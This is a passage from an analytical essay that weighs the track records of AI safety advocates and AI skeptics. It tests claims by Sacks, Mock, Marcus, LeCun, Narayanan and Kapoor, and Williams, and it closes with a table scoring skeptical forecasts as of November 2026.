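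Most of the people Sacks had in mind may have expected a single runaway AI. Many people in the AI safety community strongly disagreed with Christiano when he published his essay in 2018, so a count of forecasts from that year might have supported Sacks, though a count from 2025 might not have. Sacks offered no count for any year. Until somebody makes one, the evidence supports only the claim that some prominent people who worry about AI expected a runaway leader, and there isn't one yet.

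Two other claims need a separate test. Sacks wrote in the same post that predictions of mass job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg (2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*) answered with a survey showing a 140% jump in layoffs that July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". One month's figures can't settle a forecast about employment, and the survey's category includes other technology besides AI. In September 2026, after leaving his White House post, Sacks told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that the risks were manageable. He may be right, but the number of companies at the top of a benchmark is little evidence that he is.

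### Mock's verdict on "the doomer community"

Casey Mock makes a broader claim than Sacks, that the community's forecasts have been wrong "nearly without exception". He made it in an essay of 2 March 2026 about a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) reproduces long extracts from it. Mock's main argument in the essay is that people in the AI safety, rationalist and effective altruist communities spent years telling politicians that AI was the most consequential technology in history, so Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, naturally wanted control of it.

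To support "nearly without exception", Mock would need a list of forecasts by people who met a membership rule, with dates and outcomes, including the forecasts that came true. If 55 of 60 had failed, the phrase would be fair. In the extracts that New Savanna and Marcus reproduce, Mock names no failed forecast and says only that "the imagined trajectory keeps failing to materialize", without describing the trajectory. Mock may have given examples in the text that New Savanna cut on either side of the verdict.

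Williams blames the communities that produced Anthropic and still influence many of its employees. His own membership rule would also require him to include forecasts by people who expected AI to improve very quickly, and many of those forecasts were right. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the following years, which Williams says has "held up surprisingly well", would be one exception to the claim that the whole movement was wrong, and a fair search would probably find others.

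Mock says that the community "apparently did not consider" what a government like the present one would do with technology it had been told was so important. If that is true, it is a serious criticism of the community's political judgment, but it isn't evidence of a wrong forecast, because the community made no prediction about how Hegseth would behave. The community did predict that AI systems would do things their creators didn't intend, and Mock doesn't say in these extracts whether that prediction was wrong.

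### Several kinds of skeptic

The claim that "the skeptics were wrong" needs to be tested the same way. It usually means that AI improved faster than skeptics expected, but many skeptics were forecasting something else.

Some did say that progress was stalling. In 2022 Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a phrase his critics have quoted ever since. If he meant that AI systems' abilities would soon stop improving, he was wrong, because Epoch's index has risen faster since 2024 than before. But the title gives no date or measure, and Marcus can reply that he meant reliability and reasoning.

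His writing from the summer of 2025 is more specific. He listed faults in language models, including trouble with telling the time, counting letters and obeying the rules of chess, and a tendency to make things up. He wrote that it "beggars belief" that all of these would be solved within 24 to 36 months, which puts the deadline between the summers of 2027 and 2028. This forecast is hard to get wrong, because he will be right if even one of the faults remains. We would learn very little from that about how fast AI had improved overall.

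In the same passage, Marcus wrote that discussion of AGI risk becomes relevant only if AI can outcompete human scientists and technologists, and that he saw no evidence of this except in menial work. He was describing 2025, so nobody should score his statement as a forecast, but it has dated quickly. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Williams says others have independently verified the proof, while Common Dreams, writing at about the same time, called the claim unverified. If the proof holds up, Marcus's condition is much closer to being met.

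Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is often quoted alongside Marcus, but his main forecast is different. He has argued for years that language models alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, which is compatible with very rapid progress on benchmarks. Nobody can resolve this forecast until somebody builds human-level AI, and even then people may disagree about the result. If the successful system combines a language model with other methods, LeCun will say that the other methods were necessary, and his critics will say that most of the system's ability came from the language model. To avoid this dispute, they would need to agree now on what would make the forecast right or wrong.

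In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adapt. Someone can believe this and still expect next year's models to be much better, so evidence that AI has become very good at mathematics is not evidence against their view.

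Hanania uses this difference to answer people who say that the AI industry deserves trust because it has been right about so much. In his view, AI's rapid improvement makes the absence of growth, job losses and changes to daily life "even more puzzling". If AI had stalled, a largely unchanged economy would not be surprising.

His point limits what the industry's record can show. Someone who correctly predicted what AI could do in 2026 has been tested only on capability. Their forecast that AI will transform society also depends on assumptions about how quickly companies adopt AI, what customers and regulators allow, and which jobs involve more than the tasks AI can do. Those assumptions have been much less accurate so far.

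The lack of disruption supports Narayanan and Kapoor only weakly, because their forecast covers decades and little more than a year has passed. Someone who thinks AI will suddenly transform the economy in 2030 would also expect it to look ordinary in 2026. The evidence counts most against people who said that large effects would be visible by now.

| Skeptical forecast | Example | By November 2026 |
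|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities will soon stop improving | The usual reading of Marcus's 2022 title | Wrong on benchmarks |
| Language models' main faults won't all be solved in two to three years | Marcus in 2025 | Open until 2027 or 2028 |
| Language models alone won't reach human-level intelligence | LeCun | Unresolved |
| Economic and social effects will take decades | Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor | Fits the evidence so far, but has barely begun |
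| AI will not cause a catastrophe | Prakash Narayanan, to 2050 | Unresolved |

### "Directionally correct"

Williams tries to be fair to both sides. He counts himself among "responsible" skeptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt that superintelligence is imminent. He includes Arvind Narayanan and Steven Pinker in this group, and excludes people who confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall. He divides the view he doubts into three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He says each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale.

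In his opinion, the best skeptical arguments show at most that the predicted speed and scale are wrong. He thinks people who expect superintelligence are still "directionally correct", and that this is hugely important.

Separating direction from speed helps a government decide whether to prepare at all, since a slow version of a huge change still needs preparation, but direction alone is a poor basis for scoring forecasts. A person who said in 2020 that AI would be somewhat better in 2026 and one who said it would be godlike were both right about the direction. Much of what the camps disagree about is speed and scale, so a scorer who ignores these leaves out much of the dispute. A skeptic could use the same excuse and claim to have been directionally correct that some predictions were exaggerated.

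Williams also compares records in a way that favors one side. He writes that "the crazy AI people", as he affectionately calls them, seem to have a better record on capabilities than many of their critics. His evidence is that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, whereas Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has held up well. Both facts are correct, but he is comparing a group's forecast on a question it did badly on with one man's best-known success. A fair comparison would use the same questions for both sides. When the Forecasting Research Institute did this with its 2022 tournament, the more worried participants were not clearly more or less accurate than the rest.

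The charge of having underestimated AI is weakest against skeptics who doubt that it is dangerous. Prakash Narayanan, for example, thinks that AI may already be smarter than any individual human, and gives a 5% chance that people will have exchanged every human body for a silicon one by 2050. To show that he is wrong about doom, a critic would have to answer his argument about competition, and other skeptics' failed forecasts are not evidence against that argument.
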